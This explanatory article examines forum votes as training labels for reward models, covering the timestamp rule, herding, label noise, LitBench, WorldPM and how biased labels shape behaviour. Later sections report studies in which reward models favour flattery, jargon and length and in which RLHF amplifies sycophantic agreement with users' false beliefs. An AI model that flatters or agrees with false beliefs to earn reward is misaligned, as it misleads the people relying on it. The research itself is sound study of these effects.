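In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answer pairs, the later answer is actually better in half. Early answers have a large advantage, so the later answer scores higher in 50% of the pairs where it is better and 10% of the pairs where it is worse.

A developer who uses every pair gets 250 correct labels from the 500 pairs in which the late answer is better and 450 from the 500 in which it is worse, so 70% of the labels are correct. The timestamp rule keeps only the 300 pairs in which the late answer won. The late answer is better in 250 of these and worse in 50, so 83% of the labels are correct.

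The improvement costs a lot of data. The rule removes 250 wrong labels, but it also removes 450 correct ones.

To see when the trade is worthwhile, let $\pi$ be the share of pairs in which the later answer is better. Let $a$ be the probability that a better late answer gets the higher score, and $b$ the probability that a worse one does. The share of correct labels among the pairs that the rule keeps is

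$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Invented case | $\pi$ | $a$ | $b$ | All labels correct | Pairs kept | Kept labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large early advantage | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 30% | 83% |
| Late answers usually better | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 66% | 34% | 88% |
| Late answers usually worse | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 78% | 22% | 68% |
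| More undeserved late wins | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 63% | 38% | 67% |
| No early advantage | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 75% |

When later answers are better half the time, the rule improves accuracy if $a + b$ is less than 1, meaning that later answers win fewer than half of all pairs. If posting time gives neither answer an advantage, the rule discards half the data without improving accuracy.

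The rule makes the labels less accurate if early answers are usually better. There are then few good late answers, so undeserved wins make up a larger share of late wins. Late answers could also be better on average, because their authors can read the earlier ones and improve on them. A developer can't use the number of pairs the rule keeps to tell which case applies. The mathematics site's 67.3% could come from a large head start, from faster answerers writing better answers, or from both.

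### Lucky late answers

The rule compares how long two comments have been available, not how many people saw them. An older comment may have had fewer readers than a newer one, because readers see whatever the site places at the top.

One stray vote can give a late comment this advantage. If someone carelessly downvotes the noon comment before it has any other votes, Reddit's "best" order places the one o'clock comment above it. Readers then see the one o'clock comment first, and its lead can grow just as an early comment's would. The timestamp rule keeps the pair because the later comment got the higher score.

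A late comment can also benefit from being posted just as the thread becomes popular. Suppose 200 people read the noon comment before then, and another 600 read it afterwards, when newer comments have pushed it down the page. The later comment picks up a few quick upvotes and gets 2,000 readers. If the noon comment earns 5 net votes per hundred readers and the later one earns 3, their net scores are 40 and 60, so the label favours the later comment even though readers liked it less.

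When a later answer outscores an earlier one, this is stronger evidence that readers preferred it if the site sorts by net score than if it sorts by "best". Under net score, the later answer had to catch up from lower on the page, whereas under "best" a few quick upvotes could have lifted it above the older one.

The length of the delay also matters, but the rule ignores it. The two raspberry comments were posted two seconds apart, so neither had a meaningful head start. If the Pectinex comment had been posted three seconds sooner, the rule would have excluded the pair, even though the scores would have been equally good evidence. Stanford publishes the delay for every pair, so developers can keep only pairs with a longer delay. Anyone building a new dataset could also keep pairs posted within a few seconds of each other, regardless of which comment came first.

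### Good early answers disappear

Unless another answer appears in the same second, the first answer in a thread can enter the dataset only as the "rejected" one, paired with a later "chosen" answer.

Suppose a thread has four answers that, in order of posting, finish with 50, 10, 20 and 5 points. Of the six possible pairs, the rule keeps only the one in which the third answer beat the second, so the 50-point answer is absent from the data. With such threads, a reward model is trained on few examples of an early, direct answer that nobody improved on.

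Balancing is an alternative that keeps excellent first answers in the data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* matched high-scoring and low-scoring answers by their order of arrival in one version of its mathematics data. If first answers are equally common in both groups, arriving first can't predict the label.

They also balanced a set of link posts on several facts unrelated to the text, including the hour and weekday of posting, the author's posting record and the linked website. Before balancing, a model given only these facts ranked a high-scoring post above a low-scoring one 84% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, close to chance. But balancing can only remove influences that researchers record, and they don't usually record a lucky first vote.

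### When lateness looks like quality

Because the timestamp rule makes every chosen answer the later one, a reward model can learn to reward signs that an answer came late. Stanford randomly assigns the two comments to positions A and B, so their order in the data doesn't show which was posted later, but their wording still can.

Late comments may refer to earlier ones with phrases such as "as others have said" or "the answer above is wrong". Suppose 10% of later comments and 2% of earlier ones contain such a phrase, and that it has no effect on votes. When only one comment in a pair contains it, that comment is the chosen one 84% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with no other information about the text would give the phrase a reward of about 1.7, entirely because of how researchers selected the pairs.

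The advantage of hindsight is harder to judge, because readers have good reason to upvote a later answer that corrects an earlier mistake or mentions a software update that came out in the meantime. But a language model answering a new prompt usually has no earlier answers to correct. If it learns to imitate late answers, it copies their style without the information that made them useful.

Developers could test for this problem by adding a phrase such as "as others have said" to an answer and checking whether its reward rises. The rest of the text would stay the same, so the change in reward would measure the effect of the phrase.

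Edits cause a related problem. Stanford excluded edited posts but not edited comments, and people often add to a comment after it becomes popular. In the mathematics data, words such as "added" and "edit" predicted a high score, although the edits came after the votes. In equally large groups of stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, 1,439 high-scoring stories and 866 low-scoring ones showed signs of editing. Neither collection used the timestamp rule, so these edits are a sign of success rather than of late posting. The rule doesn't remove such edits, though a later comment has had slightly less time to be edited.

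### How LitBench applies the rule to stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses the timestamp rule to build a training dataset and a test for judging fiction. Its stories come from WritingPrompts, where several users may write stories for the same prompt. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onward, so no story appears in both.

They first removed stories that had fewer than 10 upvotes, were shorter than 50 words, or were longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). They then paired stories whose upvotes differed by at least 25% of the higher count. Since every story had at least 10 upvotes, the winner of each pair had at least 14. Finally, they applied the timestamp rule.

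In 65.25% of the resulting pairs, the chosen story was longer. A reward model could have predicted the choices fairly well from length alone, so the researchers balanced the data. They grouped the pairs into 100 bins by the difference in length and removed pairs until chosen stories were longer about as often as they were shorter. Balancing a split of 65.25% to 34.75% requires removing at least 30% of the pairs.

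The timestamp rule may have contributed to the difference in length, because someone who posts later may have spent more time writing. Readers' tastes probably contributed too, since high-scoring stories on the same forum were also longer in data without the rule.

The finished training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, and the test set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 stories. Fein and colleagues applied the same procedure to both.

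### Did the filters help?

To test their filters, Fein and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model with about a billion parameters on each of three versions of the data. They measured how often each model gave the higher reward to the chosen story in a LitBench test pair.

| Training data | Minimum upvotes | Timestamp rule | Length balancing | Pairs | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
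| Upvote filters only | 10 | No | No | 395,000 | About 65% |
| Upvote difference and posting time | None | Yes | No | 1.03 million | About 70% |
| Full LitBench procedure | 10 | Yes | Yes | 43,827 | Higher than both |

In this test, better selection helped more than additional pairs. The full procedure gave the best result with about a ninth as many pairs as the smaller of the other two sets. The paper's headline accuracy of 78% comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, so it is not comparable with the 65% and 70%.

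The five-point gap between 65% and 70% accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the timestamp rule, because the data with the rule also had 2.6 times as many pairs and no minimum of 10 upvotes. The extra pairs probably explain little of the gap, since accuracy had levelled off on both sets. Including stories with few upvotes should have made the labels less reliable, so the rule may have raised accuracy by more than five points on this test.

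However, the test favours models trained with the rule, because the later story wins every test pair. If early stories on WritingPrompts usually win, as early answers do on the mathematics site, a model trained without the rule is trained mostly on pairs in which the later story loses. If it learns to penalize signs that a story was posted late, its test accuracy falls, while a model trained with the rule benefits from the same signs. The rule could therefore raise test accuracy without making the training labels more accurate.

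The researchers balanced length in the test set, so length does not have this effect. A model that always picked the longer story would score about 50%. The model trained with the timestamp rule but without length balancing reached 70% even though it strongly favored longer stories.

A fairer comparison would use blind labels, or pairs of stories posted at almost the same time. Fein and colleagues ran a study with human readers, but they used it to check a model trained with the full procedure, not to compare the filters.

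They also examined what distinguishes chosen stories from rejected ones. A simple model using 32 automatically discovered features predicted 61.2% of the labels in held-out pairs. The ten features they list cover qualities such as introspection, wit and world-building, and none refers to timing. This suggests that obvious signs of lateness matter little in fiction, where authors rarely reply to one another. The result is weaker evidence about question threads, and features this broad would probably miss an occasional phrase or edit note.

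Li and colleagues tested six publicly available reward models trained on other data, which scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench, while the best models trained on LitBench reached 78%. Part of the difference may come from learning what WritingPrompts readers enjoy. Some may also come from learning patterns that the timestamp rule put into both the training and test pairs. The overall scores don't show how much each contributes.

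The best LitBench model also did poorly on four of five writing benchmarks from other researchers, scoring between 47% and 54% where guessing would give 50%. It scored 67% on the fifth. These benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts, many of them written by AI, so a model could judge complete human stories well and still do poorly on them. Fein and colleagues themselves list posting time among the influences on upvotes that are unrelated to a story's merit.

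## What a reward model learns from distorted votes

A reward model trained on forum votes takes the text of the answers as input, but not their vote counts, posting times or order on the page. It can therefore learn a voting distortion only if something in the text predicts it.

Herding can produce random or systematic label noise (labels that mark the weaker answer as better). If a reader upvotes the weaker answer by accident and that vote attracts others, the noise is random, because the wording of the answers doesn't reveal the accident and, over many pairs, such accidents favour no particular kind of answer. The noise is systematic if early votes go mostly to answers that arrive quickly and those answers tend to be short. Short answers then win more often than they deserve, and a model can learn to reward shortness.

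Forum votes may well contain some systematic noise. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) simulated votes in Reddit's mental health communities with voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation because more voters could choose them, but they did even better in the real data. Ranking, herding or better early comments could each explain the difference. Many early comments may also have come from bots, whose wording a reward model could easily recognize.

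### Random label noise

Let $P$ be the probability that a label favours answer A over answer B when nothing distorts the votes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels then flips regardless of the text, A wins either because it would have won and the label did not flip, or because it would have lost and the label did flip:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

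With $P = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the label favours A with probability 0.65. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ to $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. The model still ranks A first, as it would whenever fewer than half of the labels flip.

With this noise, it takes about three times as many comparisons to establish with the same confidence that A is ahead. The noise also compresses large reward gaps. With a fifth of labels flipped, no gap can exceed 1.39, so an answer that should win 99% of the time leads by 1.35 instead of 4.60.

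Researchers often study this case by flipping labels on purpose. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward, and flips 10% to 40% of the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flips up to half the labels in Anthropic's collection of 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot responses. According to the formula, flipping 25% of labels should halve the reward gap between nearly equal answers. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved at 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion.

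Accuracy changed much less. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. As the noise increased, the model made fewer correct predictions with high confidence, but it did not make more wrong ones with high confidence. This is expected if random flips shrink reward gaps without reversing them.

In other experiments, reward models also tolerated a good deal of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% random labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to its score without added noise. With only random labels, it scored 53.2%, about what guessing would give. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, although the researchers suspect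 that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge clearly.

Random label noise can give a reward model a systematic bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped, even though the flips did not favour long responses. The model relied more on length because length is easy to detect, and noise obscures it less than it obscures subtle signs of quality.

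Wu also used the models for best-of-N sampling, choosing among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels flipped gave its selected responses higher rewards as the number of candidates grew. Their scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not rise, so a developer who watched only the first model's rewards would have wrongly concluded that the responses were improving.

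It also matters which labels flip. When Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were flipped at random. Herding also reverses close pairs most easily, but it would do less damage than this experiment because it would reverse only some of them.

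### Systematic label noise

Suppose independent voters slightly prefer a thorough answer to a short one, so that the short answer's reward should be 0.5 lower. But the short answer was posted first, and the votes it attracted through its early lead add 0.8 to its log-odds of winning. The model therefore learns to score the short answer 0.3 higher than the thorough one.

The short answer's chance of winning rises from 38% to 57%, so influence has changed about 20 labels in every 100, as many as in the random example. If those flips had been random, the gap would have shrunk to −0.30 and the thorough answer would still have ranked first. The systematic flips reverse the order because they all favour the same kind of answer.

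More data makes the estimated gap more precise but does not correct the wrong order. The standard error is about 0.06 with 1,000 such pairs and about 0.006 with 100,000, but both estimates centre on +0.3.

An answer's text usually reveals the distortion only in part. If 60% of short answers were quick and the other 40% got no early advantage, the model would learn from a mixture of both and estimate a gap of about −0.02, so it would score short and thorough answers almost equally. Slower short answers would get some of the credit for votes that only the quick ones attracted.

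Influence can also distort labels by amplifying the preferences of early voters, even when it doesn't itself favour a trait such as length. If the first voters on a forum especially like confident answers and later voters follow them, the labels will reflect a real preference but exaggerate how much the whole community shares it.

Researchers call noise "instance-dependent" when the chance of a wrong label varies with the content of the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models preference data this way, with a flip probability that depends on the text and on how the two responses relate. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), preference data typically has this kind of noise, and learning accurate rewards from it remains an open problem. Such noise does not necessarily harm the ranking. If difficult questions simply lead to more mistakes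 in both directions, each gap shrinks by a different amount but keeps its sign.

### What WorldPM learned from 15 million pairs

WorldPM is the largest published test of training on forum votes. Wang and colleagues first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. They also tried filtering the Quora and Stack Exchange pairs with an existing reward model, removing every pair whose label didn't match that model's prediction. The table shows accuracy in percent.

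| Training data | Chatbot users' choices | Verifiable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

The first column of results uses the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The second uses questions whose answers a program or answer key can check. RMB takes its labels mainly from GPT-4, and the last two tests mix chat, safety, mathematics and code.

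Stack Exchange did best on every test, but this doesn't mean its voters herd less. Its answers are longer and more informative than typical Reddit comments, its moderation is stricter, and Reddit's voters may have rewarded jokes. Any of these could matter more than herding.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on all of the roughly 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They describe no control for posting time, such as the timestamp rule, so an early answer's head start remains in the labels.

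More training helped all three models detect flawed responses, such as well-written answers that were off topic or contained planted errors. The largest model also improved on all six tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on some of these tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model did not improve on any.

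More training did not improve any model's performance on three sets of subjective judgments: the Chatbot Arena choices, GPT-4's choices, and ratings by trained annotators. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in style are part of the reason. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three sets, but more training still did not help.

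Sometimes the test label was wrong. One Chatbot Arena question asks whether $a + c$ must divide $b + d$ if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The person comparing the answers chose a false proof over a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). WorldPM gave the counterexample a higher reward (0.76) than the false proof (−1.84).

The votes were also useful for later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on about 7,000 carefully labelled comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised its accuracy on one coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. In a full reinforcement learning run, starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the resulting language model's score on the company's own coding test from 56.6 to 64.5. Votes dominated by accidents and herding would probably not produce these gains.

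### Length and vote margins

Early in training, WorldPM relied heavily on length. It predicted 82% of labels correctly when the longer reply had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more training, accuracy rose on pairs where the shorter reply had won and stayed about the same on the others. The correlation between length and the model's predictions also fell, and fell further in larger models.

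Larger models thus corrected much of their early reliance on length, but they wouldn't necessarily correct a bias in the votes. Longer replies also won more often in the labels, though the model's predictions always followed length more closely than the labels did. Training brought the predictions closer to the labels. If herding had given some type of answer an undeserved advantage in the labels, a model that learned to predict them better would also learn that advantage better.

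The same caution applies to a sudden improvement late in training. After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's loss dropped sharply, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model learning a more general representation of preferences. A lower loss means the model predicts votes better, whatever caused people to vote that way.

The researchers also trained models on pairs with different gaps in net score. Averaged over the five tests in the table above, accuracy was 70.3% for gaps of 1 or 2 votes, 71.3% for gaps of 3 to 5 and of 6 to 10, and 70.7% for gaps of 11 or more. Individual tests varied more. Training on the largest gaps instead of the smallest raised the RewardBench score from 79.9% to 85.2% but lowered the RM-Bench score from 75.2% to 71.1%.

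If most errors in close pairs are random, a model with enough data can average them out, so close votes need not give much worse labels. Pairs with wide gaps contain fewer random errors but may reflect more of the early answer's advantage, as the scores on Stack Exchange's mathematics site suggest. These two effects could roughly cancel, so the similar results don't establish that either is small.

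### Are contradictory votes genuine preferences?

The researchers first assumed that forum votes were noisy and worked hard to clean them. Filtering Stack Exchange pairs raised accuracy by at most 2 points on any of the five tests. A larger trial used 2 million pairs and two strong reward models as filters, but the gains were again only about 1 or 2 points on most tests.

They then trained a model only on pairs the filter had rejected. Its accuracy was 36% on verifiable answers and about 20% on RewardBench, far worse than chance. Reversing all its predictions would have given scores of 64% and about 80%, close to those of the models trained on the pairs the filter had kept. They concluded that filtering merely imposes the older reward model's judgment on the data, and that apparent contradictions in the votes are genuine human preferences.

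The researchers have good reason to be wary of the filter, but their experiment cannot distinguish genuine preferences from mistakes. If every label were decided by a coin toss, the filter would keep the labels that happened to agree with the older reward model, and a new model trained on them would learn to imitate it. A model trained on the rejected labels would learn the opposite, because those labels would all disagree with the older model. The results would be as symmetrical as the ones the researchers observed, even though the labels contained no preferences.

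The Quora results are also a problem for their view. Removing contradictory pairs there raised accuracy by 16 points on RewardBench and 13 on RM-Bench. Some of that gain must come from the older model's choice of pairs. Still, if contradictory votes were generally useful preferences, such a large improvement without them would be surprising. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the forums to stricter quality control on Stack Exchange, which implies that at least Quora's votes contain noise.

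A better test of a genuine preference is whether it remains when people vote without seeing scores or a ranking. Voters who disagree because some want brevity and others want detail would still disagree in private, but a lead that grew from an early accidental vote would often disappear. WorldPM's data contain no private votes on the same answers, so this comparison was not possible.

The WorldPM benchmarks can't rule out herding either. Many of the tests compare a correct response with an incorrect one, or a good response with a deliberately flawed one. Herding rarely puts a very bad answer above a very good one, so a model could do well on these tests and still have learned a distorted order for decent answers. WorldPM did not improve on the subjective tests, which contain more close comparisons. Herding could explain this, but so could differences in style or errors in the test labels.

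### How models exaggerate biases in their labels

A reward model can favour a trait more consistently than the people who labelled its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined this for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen that trait and change as little else as possible. They then compared reward models' choices between the two versions with the majority choice of three people.

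On average, the reward models and chatbot judges that the researchers tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. People mildly disliked the five traits (the average correlation between more of a trait and their preferences was −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36).

The researchers traced part of this to the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Experts use technical terms more often than other people, so annotators may have chosen some of the responses with jargon for their expertise. A reward model can't easily separate the jargon from the expertise, much as it can't separate the effect of a short answer's wording on its votes from the effect of being early.

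Fine-tuning the models on new pairs in which the version with more jargon always lost reduced their disagreement with people on pairs that differed in jargon by 17 percentage points. This is good evidence that the preference for jargon came from the data and not from the way reward models work.

Some of the apparent exaggeration comes from turning rewards into choices. If the version with jargon wins 54.4% of the time and nothing else differs, the correct reward gap is 0.18. But a model that learns this gap exactly will choose that version every time. A strong preference in forced choices therefore doesn't mean that the reward gap is too large. The same applies to WorldPM's reliance on length, which was also measured from the model's choices.

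The distinction matters less once a developer uses the reward model to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, even a small scoring advantage always decides between two otherwise equal responses. A slight bias in the labels can therefore become a consistent pattern in the output, even if the reward model fits the labels correctly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied reward models trained on a mixture of curated preference datasets, not forum votes, and used only English prompts with a single response. Their results give reason to expect a reward model to pick up text features that herding favours, but they don't identify any.

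### From biased labels to biased behaviour

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a bias in labels changes what a language model writes. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, but its equations apply to any trait that a response either has or lacks, such as being short.

They begin with all possible comparisons between a response $y_1$ that has the trait and a response $y_0$ that lacks it. The bias in the labels is the average log-odds that the response with the trait wins:

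$$B = E\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the average reward gap between the two groups equals $B$. An influence that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of every short answer therefore adds 0.8 to the average reward for being short.

Responses with a trait can be favored in most comparisons and still have a negative average reward for that trait. Suppose short answers win 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons and 5% of the time in the rest. The average log-odds is then −0.11, because the strong preference against short answers in a few comparisons outweighs the slight preference for them in the others. If some questions clearly need a long answer, the average reward for brevity could therefore be negative even when a weak influence helps short answers everywhere.

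The next step is reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the share of the language model's responses that have the trait before training, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for responses with and without the trait, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the average over all responses.

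In the earlier example, influence turned a gap of −0.5 into +0.3. Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses are short, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the responses differ in no other way that affects the reward. Training on the distorted votes would raise the share of short responses to about 90%, whereas training on independent votes would lower it to about 0.3%. Real training would not go this far, because other differences between responses matter and developers stop before reaching the optimum.

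Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the bias has little effect if the starting model almost always or almost never produces the trait. The exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few short responses with exceptionally high rewards could increase the share of short responses even if the average reward gap is negative.

To test the link between rewards and behaviour, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user received a higher average reward.

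They then used best-of-N sampling on ordinary responses. Choosing from more candidates made agreement more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it, and less common on the others. This supports the claim that a reward gap changes behaviour. But the researchers didn't measure bias in the reward models' training labels, so the claim that biased labels cause the reward gap rests on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited data.

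### Has anyone measured herding in a reward model?

No published study appears to have measured how much herding changes the rewards a model gives. Researchers could measure this by collecting votes on the same answers with and without visible scores, training a reward model on each set of votes, and comparing the two models. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* estimates herding only in the votes themselves. The LitBench experiment tests the timestamp rule, which addresses posting time, not herding.

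Gao, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to compare a vote-trained model with private judgments in a 2020 paper from Microsoft, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They trained models to predict which of two Reddit replies would get more votes or more responses. They recognized that social influence could distort the votes, so they required a minimum difference in feedback and paired only replies posted within an hour of each other.

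Their vote model predicted 68.3% of held-out vote comparisons. They also asked people to choose between 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five judges per pair and no scores shown. A combination of the models for votes and responses matched these choices 62.9% of the time. Adding a model that recognized human-like text raised this to 79.2%. Forum feedback therefore helped somewhat in predicting private choices. But the two tests used different kinds of replies, so the difference between 68.3% and 62.9% doesn't measure herding.

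Other researchers have tested whether AI judges follow a majority. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false statements that most people preferred the wrong answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by 4 to 11 percentage points on four sets of human preferences. Newer models may be more resistant. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a similar cue produced a bias above the researchers' threshold in one of two judges from 2024 but in none of five from 2026.

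These judges read the majority's opinion while deciding. A reward model trained on forum votes usually receives only the answer, not what other people thought of it. Resistance to a stated majority would not protect it from herding, because the influence is already in the labels it learned from.

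## What an upvote measures and what training assumes

A forum could prevent herding by hiding its scores, and give every answer the same chance of being read by showing answers in random order. A developer would still need to know what the votes measure. A reader may upvote an answer because it solved a problem, expressed an opinion they share or made them laugh, and the training label is the same in each case.

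### Why people upvote

*The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of the wording that earns positive feedback on Reddit, cites a survey of 212 Reddit users in which about half of the values they named concerned the quality of content. The study itself estimated that negative language lowered the odds of approval and words of agreement raised them slightly. Newcomers have to work out most of this for themselves, because none of the rules in the five subreddits examined explained how to write a good contribution.

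People also upvote comments because they agree with them, and some communities encourage this. On AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. Users upvote the judgments they agree with, and the subreddit adds up the upvotes for each verdict, according to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025). A careful argument for the unpopular side can therefore score lower than a one-line comment for the popular side.

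In a survey of Reddit users, *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) found that people were more likely to upvote a view the more strongly they agreed with it. Frequent posters were also more likely to upvote, so votes probably over-represent a forum's most active members. Users rated their likelihood of upvoting at an average of 5.63 for views that matched their community's and 4.93 for views that didn't, even though votes are anonymous. Hiding scores would not remove this difference, because regular members already know what their community thinks. But these are survey answers, and people may vote differently in practice.

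Communities also have unwritten norms. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) tried to infer them for five health subreddits from 50 posts whose comments differed widely in score. Three coders compared the high-scoring comments with the low-scoring ones and listed norms that could explain the difference. This is a reasonable way to learn what a community approves of, but coders who know which comment scored higher may find a reason for it even if an early vote caused the difference. The norms they find also may not include medical accuracy.

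Dev and colleagues estimated that an author's badges on Stack Exchange also attract votes to the author's later answers. Fein and colleagues, who built the LitBench story dataset, cite research that attributes upvoting partly to altruism and a wish to express individuality. They acknowledge that they don't know what else upvotes reflect.

### What Reddit's voters prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find the preferences in a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets, including Stanford's Reddit pairs. They tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics or coding questions, so their results concern matters of judgment.

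For each pair, they converted both responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset's differences. This small neural network has to reconstruct its input from only a few active features. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at once, a feature tends to correspond to one recognizable contrast, such as a joke in one response and advice in the other.

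A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described the contrast in words. The researchers kept a description only if it matched the feature's values on other pairs. Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicted the label:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(a + bz + c\ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted coefficients. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit just because it correlates with answer length.

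The table shows how much a response's predicted win rate changes when it has more of a feature than its rival, compared with when it has less. PRISM contains conversations between paid annotators and chatbots, many about contentious subjects such as abortion. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
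|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
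| LMArena | Refusal of the user's request | −31 |

Reddit's voters favoured informality and jokes, while the annotators for PRISM and HH-RLHF disfavoured both. If a developer mixes these datasets, the reward model will be trained on some conflicting labels.

A 10-point change means an answer with an anecdote wins about 55% of the time against a similar answer with practical guidance. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. With a penalty weight of 0.1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the anecdotal answer by about 7 at the optimum. The 3-point advantage for jokes corresponds to a gap of 0.06, which would less than double the odds.

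Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations, so something other than slang may have led readers to upvote an answer. The preferences also aren't necessarily mistakes, since someone who asks how to cope with a difficult colleague may find encouragement more helpful than a list of steps. But a preference for encouragement would do more harm in a model that gives legal or medical advice.

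A dataset can measure a preference only for qualities that differ between the responses being compared. Answers in a forum thread usually address the same question, so their votes are a poor measure of relevance. This may explain a result in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), where a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes gave low scores to AI-written answers based on relevant evidence and higher scores to irrelevant answers written for related questions.

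### Stories and jokes

Votes should suit fiction and humour better than most subjects, because the reader's enjoyment is a large part of what makes a story or joke good. Fein and colleagues read 50 story pairs from LitBench and found that the winners often had a twist or surprising humour. Many losing stories felt dry or confusing, but they did not typically contain grammatical errors.

Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on these votes would agree with readers who had never seen the votes. They had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Then 10 to 13 crowd-workers, from a pool of 46 in the United States and Britain, compared each pair. They preferred the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the lower-scored one 41%.

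This is some evidence that story votes reflect tastes beyond Reddit, especially since the best off-the-shelf AI judge did no better than chance in the same study. But the comparison should have been easy, because the best and worst of 64 stories are typically about 4.7 standard deviations apart if rewards follow a normal distribution. The same reward model predicted 78% of the labels for LitBench's Reddit pairs, whose stories differed much less on average.

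The two percentages are not directly comparable because one person's choice is harder to predict than the total of many votes. The crowd-workers also judged AI-written stories and may have had different tastes from WritingPrompts readers. Any of these differences could have lowered the agreement.

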